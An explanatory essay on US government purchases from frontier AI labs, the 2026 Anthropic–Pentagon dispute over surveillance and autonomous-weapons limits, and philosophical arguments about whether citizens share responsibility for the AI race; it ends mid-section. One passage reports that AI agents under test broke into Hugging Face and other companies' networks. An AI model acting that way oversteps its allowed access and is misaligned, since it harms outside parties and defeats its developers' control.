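# Government contracts with frontier AI labs and citizens' share of responsibility for the race

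## What governments have bought from frontier AI labs

Frontier AI labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2025, governments, especially the US government, have become regular customers of these labs. Government purchases range from defense agreements with nine-figure limits to government-wide subscriptions that at first cost a dollar or less. Companies and states are racing to build more capable AI sooner than their rivals. Many AI researchers and the heads of several labs think this race carries a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control.

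If they are right, the purchases raise an ethical question for citizens, because a taxpayer who believes the labs are endangering everyone is also, in a small way, helping to fund them. Some philosophers hold that citizens of a democracy share responsibility for what their government does in their name. Others hold that only the government is responsible, and defenders of the spending reply that national security justifies it. Which answer is plausible depends partly on what the government paid, what the labs agreed to do in return, and who set the terms of use.

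### The Pentagon agreements of July 2025

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on July 14, 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The office wanted the labs to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of steps on its own. It used other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules and suit prototypes. The announcement didn't say how long the agreements would last, but Anthropic's has a two-year term, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's later dispute with the Pentagon.

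A ceiling is the most that the Pentagon may pay under an agreement, and the department can spend far less. The four ceilings add up to $800 million, but the actual spending is hard to trace. In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing on the choices before Congress, Harris and Cho report that the only Anthropic contract they found on USAspending.gov, the government's public spending database, was a State Department award of $18,960. The public record therefore doesn't support the claim that taxpayers have put $800 million into these four labs through the 2025 agreements.

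In September 2026, The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, based on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, that it had obtained through a freedom-of-information suit. According to the article, the labs agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses included warfighting, automated decision-making, logistics and intelligence.

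The labs also agreed to exchange information with the Pentagon. The Pentagon may give them datasets for measuring how well a model does military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The labs brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and where they expect the technology to go, and they comment on its AI strategy. Google was also to report on the AI tactics of US adversaries. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies were to join officers in tabletop exercises, which are games that simulate real situations. The labs were to forecast the risks that their own next models might bring, so that the department could "avoid strategic surprise".

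The Pentagon was buying a working relationship as well as software. One hope stated in the contract language for all four companies was "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. This matters for responsibility because a customer who helps improve a product contributes to it in a way that someone who only uses it does not. However, the papers show only what the labs agreed to do, not how much of it they did or how far it changed the models they sell to everyone else.

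Later amendments added more work, but the government redacted the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. An OpenAI amendment dated February 27, 2026 provides for company engineers to work alongside military staff, including in combatant commands. It also has a section headed "System Oversight" whose text is entirely redacted. The Intercept found no such section in the released papers for Google or xAI, though the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks. Two documents suggested that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI to make its model refuse fewer military requests. Both said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision.

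### The near-free deals and what replaced them

Civilian agencies bought on quite different terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's shared purchasing, sets one price for a product across government through its OneGov program. In August 2025 it announced that agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organizations, for $1 per agency for a year. On August 12, Anthropic also offered Claude for $1, to Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch. Google offered Gemini for $0.47 per agency. In September GSA added xAI's Grok at $0.42 per agency for eighteen months, and xAI committed engineers to help agencies use it.

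At those prices, the labs earn very little from the offers. A hundred agencies taking up the Grok offer would pay xAI $42 in total. The labs gained users instead. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders under the AI offers, which made the tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*. The official, Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, put the government's savings from the AI offers at $1.4 billion and said that prices would "eventually increase".

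Sources disagree about the price of Claude. GSA's announcement of August 2025 lists it as $1 per agency. Fourteen months later, FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount* and the Indian magazine Business Today all gave it as $1 per user. Anthropic had by then extended the original offer to the end of October 2026, and the terms may have changed with the extension. Covering 100,000 employees would cost a department $1 under the first price and $100,000 under the second. Both prices were nominal compared with OpenAI's standard license fee for government users, which was $15 per person per month.

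In the autumn of 2026, two of the four labs moved from nominal prices to discounts on their usual rates. OpenAI's new agreement took effect on October 1 and runs to the end of 2028. MeriTalk's *GSA Expands OneGov Offerings With OpenAI’s ChatGPT* reports a 50% discount on tokens, the small units of text by which labs meter the use of a model, with no license fee or minimum spend. The offer extends to state, local and tribal governments. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reported that it could reach about 23 million public employees, up from the million or so who already had ChatGPT. On October 27, GSA announced a similar arrangement with Anthropic at 40% off.

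Google and xAI have not followed. As of its November 25, 2026 update, *Buy SI*, GSA's price list for AI, still listed Gemini at $0.47 per agency until February 2027 and Grok at $0.42 until March 2027. It also shows Anthropic's discount lasting until January 2029.

The switch to metered pricing means every query adds to the government's bill. Under the near-free deals, an agency's heavy use of Claude cost taxpayers nothing extra, and Anthropic covered the expense of running it. Anthropic estimates that its new deal could save the government $1 billion. If it calculated that saving from its list prices, a 40% discount would imply about $1.5 billion in actual payments, far more than the ceiling on its Pentagon agreement, though no agency has committed to spending anything.

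The "SI" in the title of GSA's price list stands for "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies now use for AI. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and most would not apply the word to a chatbot that drafts memos. The government applies the term to everything on the list, including chatbots and contact-center software. The price table on the same page is still headed "Available AI Solutions and Pricing".

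Governments outside the United States buy from the same companies, usually on a smaller scale. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that Britain's Ministry of Justice would buy ChatGPT Enterprise for about 2,500 of its staff. This is an ordinary office purchase, more like the OneGov deals than the Pentagon's prototypes. The ethical argument centers on American purchases because some are military, and because the United States government has authority over the labs and is also their customer.

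### The dispute over Anthropic's two limits

In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic publicly disputed the terms on which the government buys Anthropic's model, Claude. American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, had run a version for national-security users since March 2025. Anthropic's usage policy for that version was looser than its commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. The two uses it prohibited were mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person making the decision.

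In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked for an any-lawful-use term, which lets the government use a system for any lawful purpose, even one the seller's policy prohibits. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include such a term. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

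Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible forms of monitoring that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote the existing rules, so "lawful" is too weak a limit. He also thought that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he argued that current models are not reliable enough for a task where a mistake can kill the wrong people. He offered several times to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it preferred.

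The Pentagon's case rested on authority and reliability. Hegseth told Anthropic at a February 24 meeting that its concerns were "understandable" but that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He later wrote that military decisions belong to the commander-in-chief and the American people, not to "unelected tech executives". Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, raised a practical concern in a March 2 memorandum, writing that Anthropic wanted terms stricter than the law and had claimed an approval role in operations. He later said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude during an active operation.

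Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a group aligned with the administration, made the point more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He wrote of the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". This argument has some force even for people who share Anthropic's worries, because voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance but not a company's board. Anthropic answers that a seller may decline to sell for a purpose it thinks unsafe, and that doing so is not the same as commanding the military.

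Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept. If it did not, he said, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Anthropic refused. That afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of sensitive military systems. OpenAI reached an agreement for classified networks at almost the same time. OpenAI says its contract rules out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, which are close to the uses Anthropic had refused to allow. By May 1 the Pentagon had also agreed on terms for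 classified systems with xAI, Google and six other technology companies.

Anthropic sued twice because Hegseth had relied on two statutes that are challenged in different courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. She also held that the designation did not fit the statute before her, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She noted that on March 4, the day after the designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". She accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor, and her ruling did not oblige it to buy Claude.

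On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for the government on the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a security risk, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. On the First Amendment, he held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for its advocacy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had meant the act for threats such as foreign sabotage and that under the majority's reading a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

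The two outcomes are less contradictory than they look. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and Katsas read "manipulate" to include open and well-meant changes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* summarizes the test as what a supplier does to a product's function, not why. The law firm Steptoe points out in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) that the appeals judges did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had acted without a bad motive. The judges held that motive did not matter under the statute before them.

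The judges interpreted the facts differently. Lin gave weight to undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot reach, alter or switch off a model after delivering it, and that the Pentagon tests each model before using it. Katsas focused on the company's power over a model during training. Because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", he wrote, officials could reasonably fear that a defense system would "fail to engage". Lin noted that, before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation Michael complained of. The appeals court thought the episode had left officials with reasonable doubts about how Claude would behave.

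On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing mainly that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On November 18, the administration urged the court to deny the request, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The exclusion stayed in force in the meantime. By September, according to Michael, the Pentagon had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other labs (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Civilian agencies, however, moved back toward Anthropic. GSA had dropped the company in February, restored it after Lin's preliminary ruling in March, and then signed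 the 40% discount a month after the Pentagon won its appeal.

The dispute was only about how the government may use a finished model. Neither of Anthropic's limits affects how fast labs train more powerful models, what safety tests they run first, or when they would stop. Even if the Pentagon had accepted both limits, it would still have been buying from a company in the race. People who worry about unlawful surveillance and people who worry about catastrophe may both object to the contracts, but for different reasons, and they would ask for different terms.

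### The alleged wrong and three kinds of responsibility

Complicity is responsibility for contributing to, or taking part in, a wrong that someone else carries out. A getaway driver is complicit in a robbery, but if the passengers are bank staff moving the bank's own cash, there is no robbery to be complicit in. Likewise, if the labs do nothing wrong by racing, taxpayers cannot be complicit in the race, however much they pay. They might still be complicit in something else. The Intercept cites a *Wall Street Journal* report of March 2026 that US Central Command used Claude to help identify targets in Iran. An unlawful strike would be a separate wrong, and the argument about it would have to rest on the laws of war rather than the dangers of the technology.

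The case that the labs do wrong begins with the principle that exposing people to a serious chance of death without their consent wrongs them, even if the danger passes, unless there is a good enough justification. A man who fires a rifle over a crowd wrongs the people in it even if he hits nobody. Critics say the labs are doing something similar to everyone alive by training systems they cannot reliably control, and doing it faster than they would otherwise choose because their rivals are doing the same. Most of the people at risk have had no say, and on this view the hoped-for benefits do not entitle a private company to take that risk for them.

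A defender of the labs could compare frontier AI to driving. Drivers impose small risks on other people, but nobody thinks this wrong when the risk is low and everyone gains. Frontier AI might be similar, with better medicine and cheaper services as the gains. The defender could also argue that a careful lab lowers the total danger by staying in the race, because only careless labs would remain if it left.

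Much therefore depends on the size of the risk. Expected deaths are the chance of killing everyone multiplied by the roughly eight billion people alive. A one-in-a-million chance gives 8,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-hundred chance gives 80 million, about the toll of the Second World War. Someone who accepts the lower figure may reasonably see an industry with a serious accident problem, while someone who accepts the higher one will struggle to imagine what could justify continuing.

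The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind supplied part of the evidence in 2023, when they signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In April 2026, Harris and Cho recount, Anthropic gave a new model, Mythos Preview, to only about 50 partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The US government showed some alarm too. In June the Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, then lifted them after eighteen days.

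In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to The Intercept, OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that semi-autonomous models broke into other companies' computer networks during testing.

These incidents are good evidence that leading labs can lose control of the systems they are testing, and that this can harm outsiders. They are much weaker evidence about the odds of mass death, because breaking into a company's network is a long way from causing a catastrophe. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, is alarmed by the break-ins but doubts the larger claims. Companies have something to gain when people think the technology they sell is immensely powerful, and Khlaaf told The Intercept that the labs' risk forecasts have been light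 on evidence and tend to stress dangers that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race and "speculative 'existential' risks".

That is a reason to discount what the labs say, but people with less to sell have similar worries. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The answers were educated guesses and varied enormously, but they make it difficult to treat the risk as negligible. The claim that the labs wrong people by racing is best treated as serious but unproven, so any charge of complicity against the citizens of a state that buys from them is uncertain too.

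Even if the labs do wrong, not everyone connected with them is necessarily to blame. A person is to blame for a wrong if they are at fault for it and open to moral criticism. That usually requires that they knew, or should have known, what was going on and could reasonably have acted otherwise. An under secretary who negotiates a contract meets those conditions far more easily than a nurse in Ohio whose employer withholds income tax from her pay.

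Remedial responsibility, as the political philosopher David Miller uses the term, is a duty to help stop or repair a harm, and a person can have it without being to blame. For example, someone who buys a secondhand bicycle in good faith and later learns that it was stolen has done nothing wrong, but she ought to give it back. If citizens are in roughly the same position with the AI contracts, it would be wrong to criticize them for the past, but they might still owe some effort to change the terms on which their government buys. They could be blamed later if they understood the problem, had a fair chance to act and did nothing.

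## The view that citizens share responsibility

If the Pentagon had spent the full $800 million allowed by its four 2025 agreements, the cost would have been less than $2.50 per American, and one person's refusal to pay would have changed nothing. Levine writes in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* that most people grow up assuming they are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could have controlled whether it happened. By that standard, an individual taxpayer would seem not to be responsible. But Levine points out that groups can do terrible things while every member truthfully says that they made no difference and had no control.

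Four philosophers have argued that citizens share responsibility for what their state does. Two conclude that citizens are to blame, and two that they have remedial responsibility. All four arguments start from a wrong by the state. Here, that wrong would be buying from the labs and so contributing to the danger they put everyone in. The arguments therefore apply only if the labs do wrong by racing and the government does wrong by buying from them.

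### Taking part without making a difference

Christopher Kutz developed his answer in *Complicity* (2000). One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircrews took part that the city would have burned without any one of them, yet it seems absurd that none of them answers for the deaths. Kutz's solution is to ask what each person meant to be part of. Applied to the AI deals, his argument runs:

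1. A person is accountable for a wrong that a group does if she intentionally takes part in it, whatever difference her own part makes.
2. She takes part intentionally if she means to do her share of what the group is doing. She need not want the group to succeed.
3. Citizens who vote and pay tax mean to do their share of what the state does.
4. The state does wrong by buying from the labs.

*Conclusion (blame): these citizens are accountable for the wrong, though usually far less to blame than the officials who planned it.*

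The third premise extends Kutz's account, which, as Anne Schwenkenbecher notes in *Comments on Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* (2024), was not specifically about citizens and their states. This premise is also the weakest step in the argument. An airman over Dresden knew what his crew was doing, but a nurse whose employer withholds her tax probably isn't thinking of any particular purchase. Kutz thinks that participation involves "reflective or deliberative self-awareness" of how one's own part serves the whole. Brian Lawson, in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing* (2013), argues for widening Kutz's principle from intentional to knowing participation. That would make it easier to include a taxpayer who has read about the contracts and pays anyway, but not one who has never heard of them.

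Avia Pasternak builds on Kutz to answer a different question. In *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* (2021), she asks whether a state that owes reparations may charge citizens who played no obvious part in its crimes. She thinks that in a democracy it usually may:

1. A state sets its own goals, and its citizens know that they will disagree with some of them.
2. A citizen who means to help keep the state running, or at least recognizes that she does, takes part in what it decides. This includes policies that she opposes or knows nothing about.
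3. Her participation must be genuine, so the state must not have forced it on her against her will or brainwashed her into it.
4. Most citizens of democracies meet these conditions.
5. The state does wrong by buying from the labs.

*Conclusion (remedial responsibility): most citizens should accept a share of the cost of putting the wrong right, whether or not they are to blame.*

One review essay on the book is aptly titled *Citizenship as strict liability* (2022). Strict liability is legal liability without fault, as when a manufacturer pays for an injury even though it took all reasonable care. Pasternak doesn't try to match each citizen's share to their causal role, because she thinks this would usually be too difficult or expensive.

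The argument applies to a great many people. One of Pasternak's examples is a pacifist scientist who works in a laboratory funded by the defense ministry and so shares in the authorship of the state's military acts. Schwenkenbecher tests the view on Spain in 2003, when polls found that more than 90% of the public opposed joining the war in Iraq. The state could still charge those people for the damage on Pasternak's view. Schwenkenbecher finds this hard to accept, but she credits the account with explaining why citizens cannot easily opt out of what their state does.

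Pasternak argues that state secrecy releases citizens from responsibility only when the secret is deep, meaning that the state does something so far outside its brief that citizens could not accept it as part of their common project. Shallow secrets, such as ordinary intelligence operations, do not release them. The redactions in the Pentagon's AI contracts look shallow, since the public knows that the agreements exist and roughly what they are for. If a redacted passage turned out to hide mass surveillance of Americans, citizens would have a much better claim to be released from responsibility for that surveillance.

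She also exempts people who see the state as an alien force and would leave if they could, and most citizens of non-democratic states. Her argument would therefore apply to most Americans but few Chinese citizens, even if the Chinese government bought from its own labs on the same terms. Schwenkenbecher objects that people can feel alienated for bad reasons. A man who wrongly believes that the government is plotting against him might escape his share of responsibility, while his better-informed neighbor would not. She suggests exempting only those who have taken proper care in forming their beliefs.

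### Votes, benefits and money

Eric Beerbohm, in *In Our Name* (2012), keeps the causal link that Kutz gives up. He grants that one vote has almost no chance of deciding an election. But it still changes the tally, and a wide margin can help a president to claim a mandate. His argument, applied to the deals, is:

1. A citizen is liable for what she causally contributes to a political injustice through her role in a democracy.
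2. A vote can contribute without being decisive. So can a failure to try to reform unjust institutions.
3. Citizens elect the governments that sign the AI deals, and they support and benefit from the institutions that carry them out.
4. The deals are unjust.

*Conclusion (blame): these citizens are accessories to the injustice.*

An accessory plays a secondary part in an injustice. Beerbohm reserves "coprincipal" for someone who deliberately acts with others to bring an injustice about, and few voters do that. Someone who campaigned for a ballot measure to fund the labs would come closer to being a coprincipal. Voting for the losing side doesn't completely clear a citizen, because she still supports the institutions and benefits from them. Ignorance doesn't completely clear her either, because Beerbohm thinks citizens have a duty to form and test views about justice.

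Taxes fit the argument less clearly. They help pay for the deals, but the first premise covers contributions people make through a democratic role, and foreign residents pay tax without a vote. Paying tax may count more as support for the state than as funding for these deals.

A reviewer of *In Our Name* objects that voters have very little control over the acts they are said to be accessories to. They must use one ballot to judge the last term and guess about the next, and much of what representatives do is hidden from them. For example, Americans voted in November 2024, eight months before the Pentagon announced its AI agreements. A landlord who lets a flat to a man who later burgles the neighbors has in a sense contributed to the burglary, but nobody would call the landlord an accessory. The case for blaming those voters has to rest mainly on what they did, or failed to do, once the deals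 were public.

### Authority without consent

For Anna Stilz, a citizen can share responsibility without doing anything in particular. Her article *Collective Responsibility and the State* (2011) argues from what a state does for its citizens:

1. People need a common system of law to define and protect their basic rights, such as rights over their bodies and property.
2. A citizen therefore has to accept the authority of a state that protects those rights and gives her a say, even if she never agreed to it.
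3. Such a state acts with her authority, so she must help to put right the wrongs it does.
4. The United States is broadly a state of this kind, and it does wrong by buying from the labs.

*Conclusion (remedial responsibility): citizens have a duty to help repair the wrong.*

Stilz calls this "task responsibility", meaning a share in the task of repair. A client may have to pay for damage that her lawyer did while acting for her, even though the mistake was the lawyer's. Christine Hobden makes a stronger claim, that democratic citizens are collectively culpable for what their state does wrong, which Stilz examines in *Are citizens responsible for global wrongs?*

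Steinhoff (2013), in *Two Failed Accounts of Citizen Responsibility for State Action*, argues that Stilz relies on an implausible assumption about how political obligation and authorization are related. The doubtful step is from the second premise to the third. A tenant may have to follow her building's rules, but that doesn't make her a party to the landlord's tax fraud. Stilz needs to explain why a citizen's duty to obey is different.

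Steinhoff also thinks the argument is redundant unless the state lets citizens decide whether to compensate the victims. If the state taxes them to fund compensation, citizens who must obey the law already have to pay. This objection has less force for AI because no American government has levied a tax to make up for the dangers of the race, so citizens can't rely on one to determine whether they owe anything.

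According to *Collective Responsibility for Unjust Wars* (2012), Stilz's reasoning covers only state acts that are unjustified but excusable, and the invasion of Iraq, her main example, was not one of them. The AI deals might fit better. An official could have bought from the labs in the reasonable but mistaken belief that a hostile state would otherwise get ahead. The purchase would then be unjustified but excusable.

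### How much blame

Calling someone an accessory does not establish how badly she has behaved. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin devised a way to grade complicity. They use the word more narrowly than most people do, defining it in their précis of the book (2017) as a secondary contribution, "causal (or potentially causal)", to a wrong that somebody else commits. On this definition, a getaway driver who belongs to the gang is a co-principal rather than complicit, because he is committing the robbery too. A person whose act could not have contributed isn't complicit either, although she may have done something else wrong.

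Their formula, in words, is:

**Pro tanto blameworthiness for complicity = a function of (badness of the principal wrong, responsibility for the contributory act, extent of the contribution, extent of shared purpose)**

"Pro tanto" means as far as this one consideration goes, before weighing any good the act also did. A person's responsibility depends on whether she acted voluntarily, and on whether she knew, or could and should have known, that she was contributing to something and that it was wrong. She is not to blame if any of these conditions is completely unmet.

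Reagle's *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the function as CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP), where CB is the blame, RF the responsibility, BF the badness of the wrong, CF the contribution and SP the shared purpose. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit but not to blame, because his RF is zero. An engineer who knowingly helps to build an oppressive system because her boss told her to has little or no SP, but she still bears some blame under the first term.

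A taxpayer's contribution to the AI race is minute, but the wrong may be enormous. The first half of the formula multiplies the contribution by the badness of the wrong, and since nobody has a scale for either, it cannot show whether the result is trivial. In Reagle's version, the second half leaves out the badness of the wrong, so sharing a murderer's purpose adds no more blame than sharing a shoplifter's to the same extent. The formula is best treated as a rough guide to what matters.

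Purpose is also hard to identify in this case. The labs want to build more capable AI before their rivals do, not to kill anyone. Voters share that purpose to some extent if they want America to win the contest, but not if they only want shorter queues at the passport office.

Lepora and Goodin give a more useful test for the size of a contribution. A contribution is essential if the wrong could not easily have happened without it, and potentially essential if it would have been necessary in some of the ways the wrong might have happened. A second assassin who waits in case the first one misses makes a potentially essential contribution, and so does a voter, because elections are occasionally very close. It is difficult to imagine any way that the AI deals would fall through without one person's $2.50.

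In another of their cases, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman. Jim's act is worse, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acts under duress. Lepora and Goodin conclude that each person's blame depends on the wrong itself, not on how much blame the other deserves. If they are right, a citizen could not clear herself just by showing that the labs' executives had an excuse.

Complicity can be the right choice. Oskar Schindler contributed to the German war effort and saved more than a thousand Jews. A review of *On Complicity and Compromise* quotes the book's conclusion that complicity "may be the best thing to do in a bad situation". The taxes that pay for AI contracts also pay for hospitals and courts, so a citizen could be complicit in a small way and still be right to pay them.

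### Five test cases

Applying the four arguments to particular people makes their differences easier to see. Suppose that five adults live in the United States and obey its laws. The first votes for the administration partly because she favors the AI deals. The second votes but has never heard of the deals. The third votes for the opposition and campaigns against them. The fourth is a long-term foreign resident who pays tax but has no vote, and the fifth is a citizen who votes but is too poor to owe any tax. All four philosophers wrote before the deals existed, so the verdicts below are inferences from their premises.

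| | Kutz: to blame? | Beerbohm: to blame? | Pasternak: owes repair? | Stilz: owes repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter who favors the deals | Yes | Yes, as an accessory | Yes | Yes |
| Voter who never heard of them | Probably not | Yes, if she should have known | Yes, unless the secrecy was deep | Yes |
| Outspoken opponent | Somewhat, if she means to do her part in the state | Slightly, for her support and benefits | Yes, unless deeply alienated | Yes |
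| Non-citizen who pays tax | Perhaps, if she knows what she is helping to fund | Doubtful, since she has no vote | Unclear | Probably not |
| Citizen who pays no tax | Yes, if she knows of the deals and means to take part | Yes, as an accessory | Yes | Yes |

On these views, citizens share responsibility by taking part in the state, voting in it or living under its authority. A citizen who pays no tax is therefore in much the same position as the others, although people who object to the deals often say "my taxes are paying for this".

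The philosophers disagree most about the voter who has never heard of the deals. Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because she could be blameless, as Kutz's premises suggest, and still owe a share of the repair, as Pasternak and Stilz hold. Kutz and Beerbohm do conflict, since Kutz's emphasis on self-awareness would excuse her, while Beerbohm may regard her ignorance as part of what she did wrong. Lepora and Goodin's "could and should have known" is a reasonable middle position. By that standard, a voter with two jobs and a sick child has a better excuse than one who reads the news every day and skips anything about AI.

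The opponent understands the deals better than anyone else in the table, so she most clearly meets the knowledge condition for blame. Her neighbor, who never looked into the matter, seems less blameworthy. The opponent does not share the labs' purpose, which lowers her blame, and her protests may offset some of her contribution. Still, a theory of complicity that gave people a reason to stay ignorant would be a poor one, which supports Beerbohm's view that citizens have a duty to inform themselves.

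A resident non-citizen is a difficult case for Pasternak and Stilz. She pays tax, obeys the law and may know that she is helping to keep the state running, which is most of what Pasternak requires for a citizen to share responsibility. The state also protects her basic rights, but she has no say in its decisions. If that excuses her from repair, then Stilz's argument depends more on the vote than on the protection of rights. In practice she would have to pay anyway, since the cost of reparations falls on residents generally.

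Holly Lawford-Smith would reject nearly every "yes" in the table, because she thinks that the government acts and ordinary citizens do not.

### A harm that may never happen

Philosophers developed these arguments with wars and historical injustices in mind, which have identifiable victims. The AI race has not caused mass death and may never do so. Uncertainty about whether a citizen's vote or money contributes anything to the race is easy to confuse with uncertainty about whether the race will end in catastrophe.

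Lepora and Goodin hold that a potential contribution is enough for complicity, so citizens can be complicit even if it is uncertain whether they contributed. But the contribution must be to a wrong that someone actually commits. The charge against citizens therefore requires that exposing people to the risk is already a wrong, as it is when a man fires a rifle over a crowd. If only the catastrophe itself would be wrong, citizens are not yet complicit.

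Kutz could accept the point about the rifle and keep most of his view. An air force that attacks a city and misses has still attacked it, and its crews have still taken part. The crews would deserve a different response, since there would be nobody to mourn, but the people in the city could still resent what they had done.

Beerbohm has more to explain, because he makes citizens liable for what they contribute. If the deals raised the chance of everyone's death by one in a million, that would mean 8,000 expected deaths, or one for every 42,500 Americans. Nobody has measured the actual change in risk, which could be zero, or negative if government customers make the labs more careful. The average is also misleading, because the risk would not have fallen by one citizen's share if she had stayed at home on election day. Beerbohm could avoid the arithmetic by saying that the injustice lies in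 putting people in danger without giving them a say, which would already have been done whatever the odds turned out to be.

Stilz and Pasternak face a different problem, because a catastrophe that hasn't happened can't be repaired, and human extinction would leave nobody to repair the damage. Smaller harms are easier to repair. For example, someone could compensate a company whose network an AI agent had broken into. For the largest harms, both philosophers would have to say that the duty is to reduce the danger beforehand. Citizens might then have to accept more expensive software, slower adoption or higher spending on safety tests. Pasternak could add that these burdens are like any others that a state's wrongs impose on the people who take part in the state.

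Stilz's argument, however, begins with a state that protects basic rights, and a state that helps expose its own citizens to a serious chance of death protects them less well. She could reply that every state permits some danger, on its roads for example, and keeps its authority as long as it makes a reasonable effort to protect people. That reply is convincing for small risks but becomes less convincing as the risk grows, so her argument may be weakest where the wrong would be most serious.

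If two otherwise identical races ended differently by luck, one in disaster and the other without harm, it would be odd to think that taxpayers in the first had behaved worse. Collins and de Haan, in *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, distinguish the scope of a person's blame (how much she has to answer for) from its degree. They think she mostly controls the degree, although luck limits even that control. On this view, a catastrophe could greatly increase what citizens have to answer for without making each of them much more blameworthy.

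The uncertainty also affects what citizens ought to have known. Even AI researchers disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe, so it would be unfair to say that a voter should have known the labs were doing wrong. At most, she should have known that many serious people thought so. If she looked into the question and concluded that the risk was small, she may be mistaken without being at fault.

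## The view that responsibility stops with the government

Holly Lawford-Smith argues in *Not in their name* (2019) that ordinary citizens are almost never to blame for what their state does, because they do not belong to the group that carries out its policies. People usually excuse citizens because they opposed a policy, but Lawford-Smith's argument also excuses those who supported it.

A football club's supporters often say "we signed him" when a new striker arrives. Their tickets helped to pay for him, but the club signed him and they are not the club. Lawford-Smith thinks citizens are in a similar position when their state acts. With the AI deals as the example, her reasoning is:

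1. A group can be at fault only if it is organized well enough to set its own aims and to choose between options on moral grounds.
2. A group's fault passes only to its members, according to their roles.
3. The government, meaning the legislature, the executive, the courts and the people they employ, is organized in this way. The citizens as a whole are not.
4. The government signs the AI deals.

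*Conclusion (no blame): whatever fault there is in the deals does not pass to ordinary citizens.*

The state in this sense is fairly small. Lawford-Smith puts the Australian state at roughly 300,000 people, in a country of about 25 million.

### What makes a group an agent

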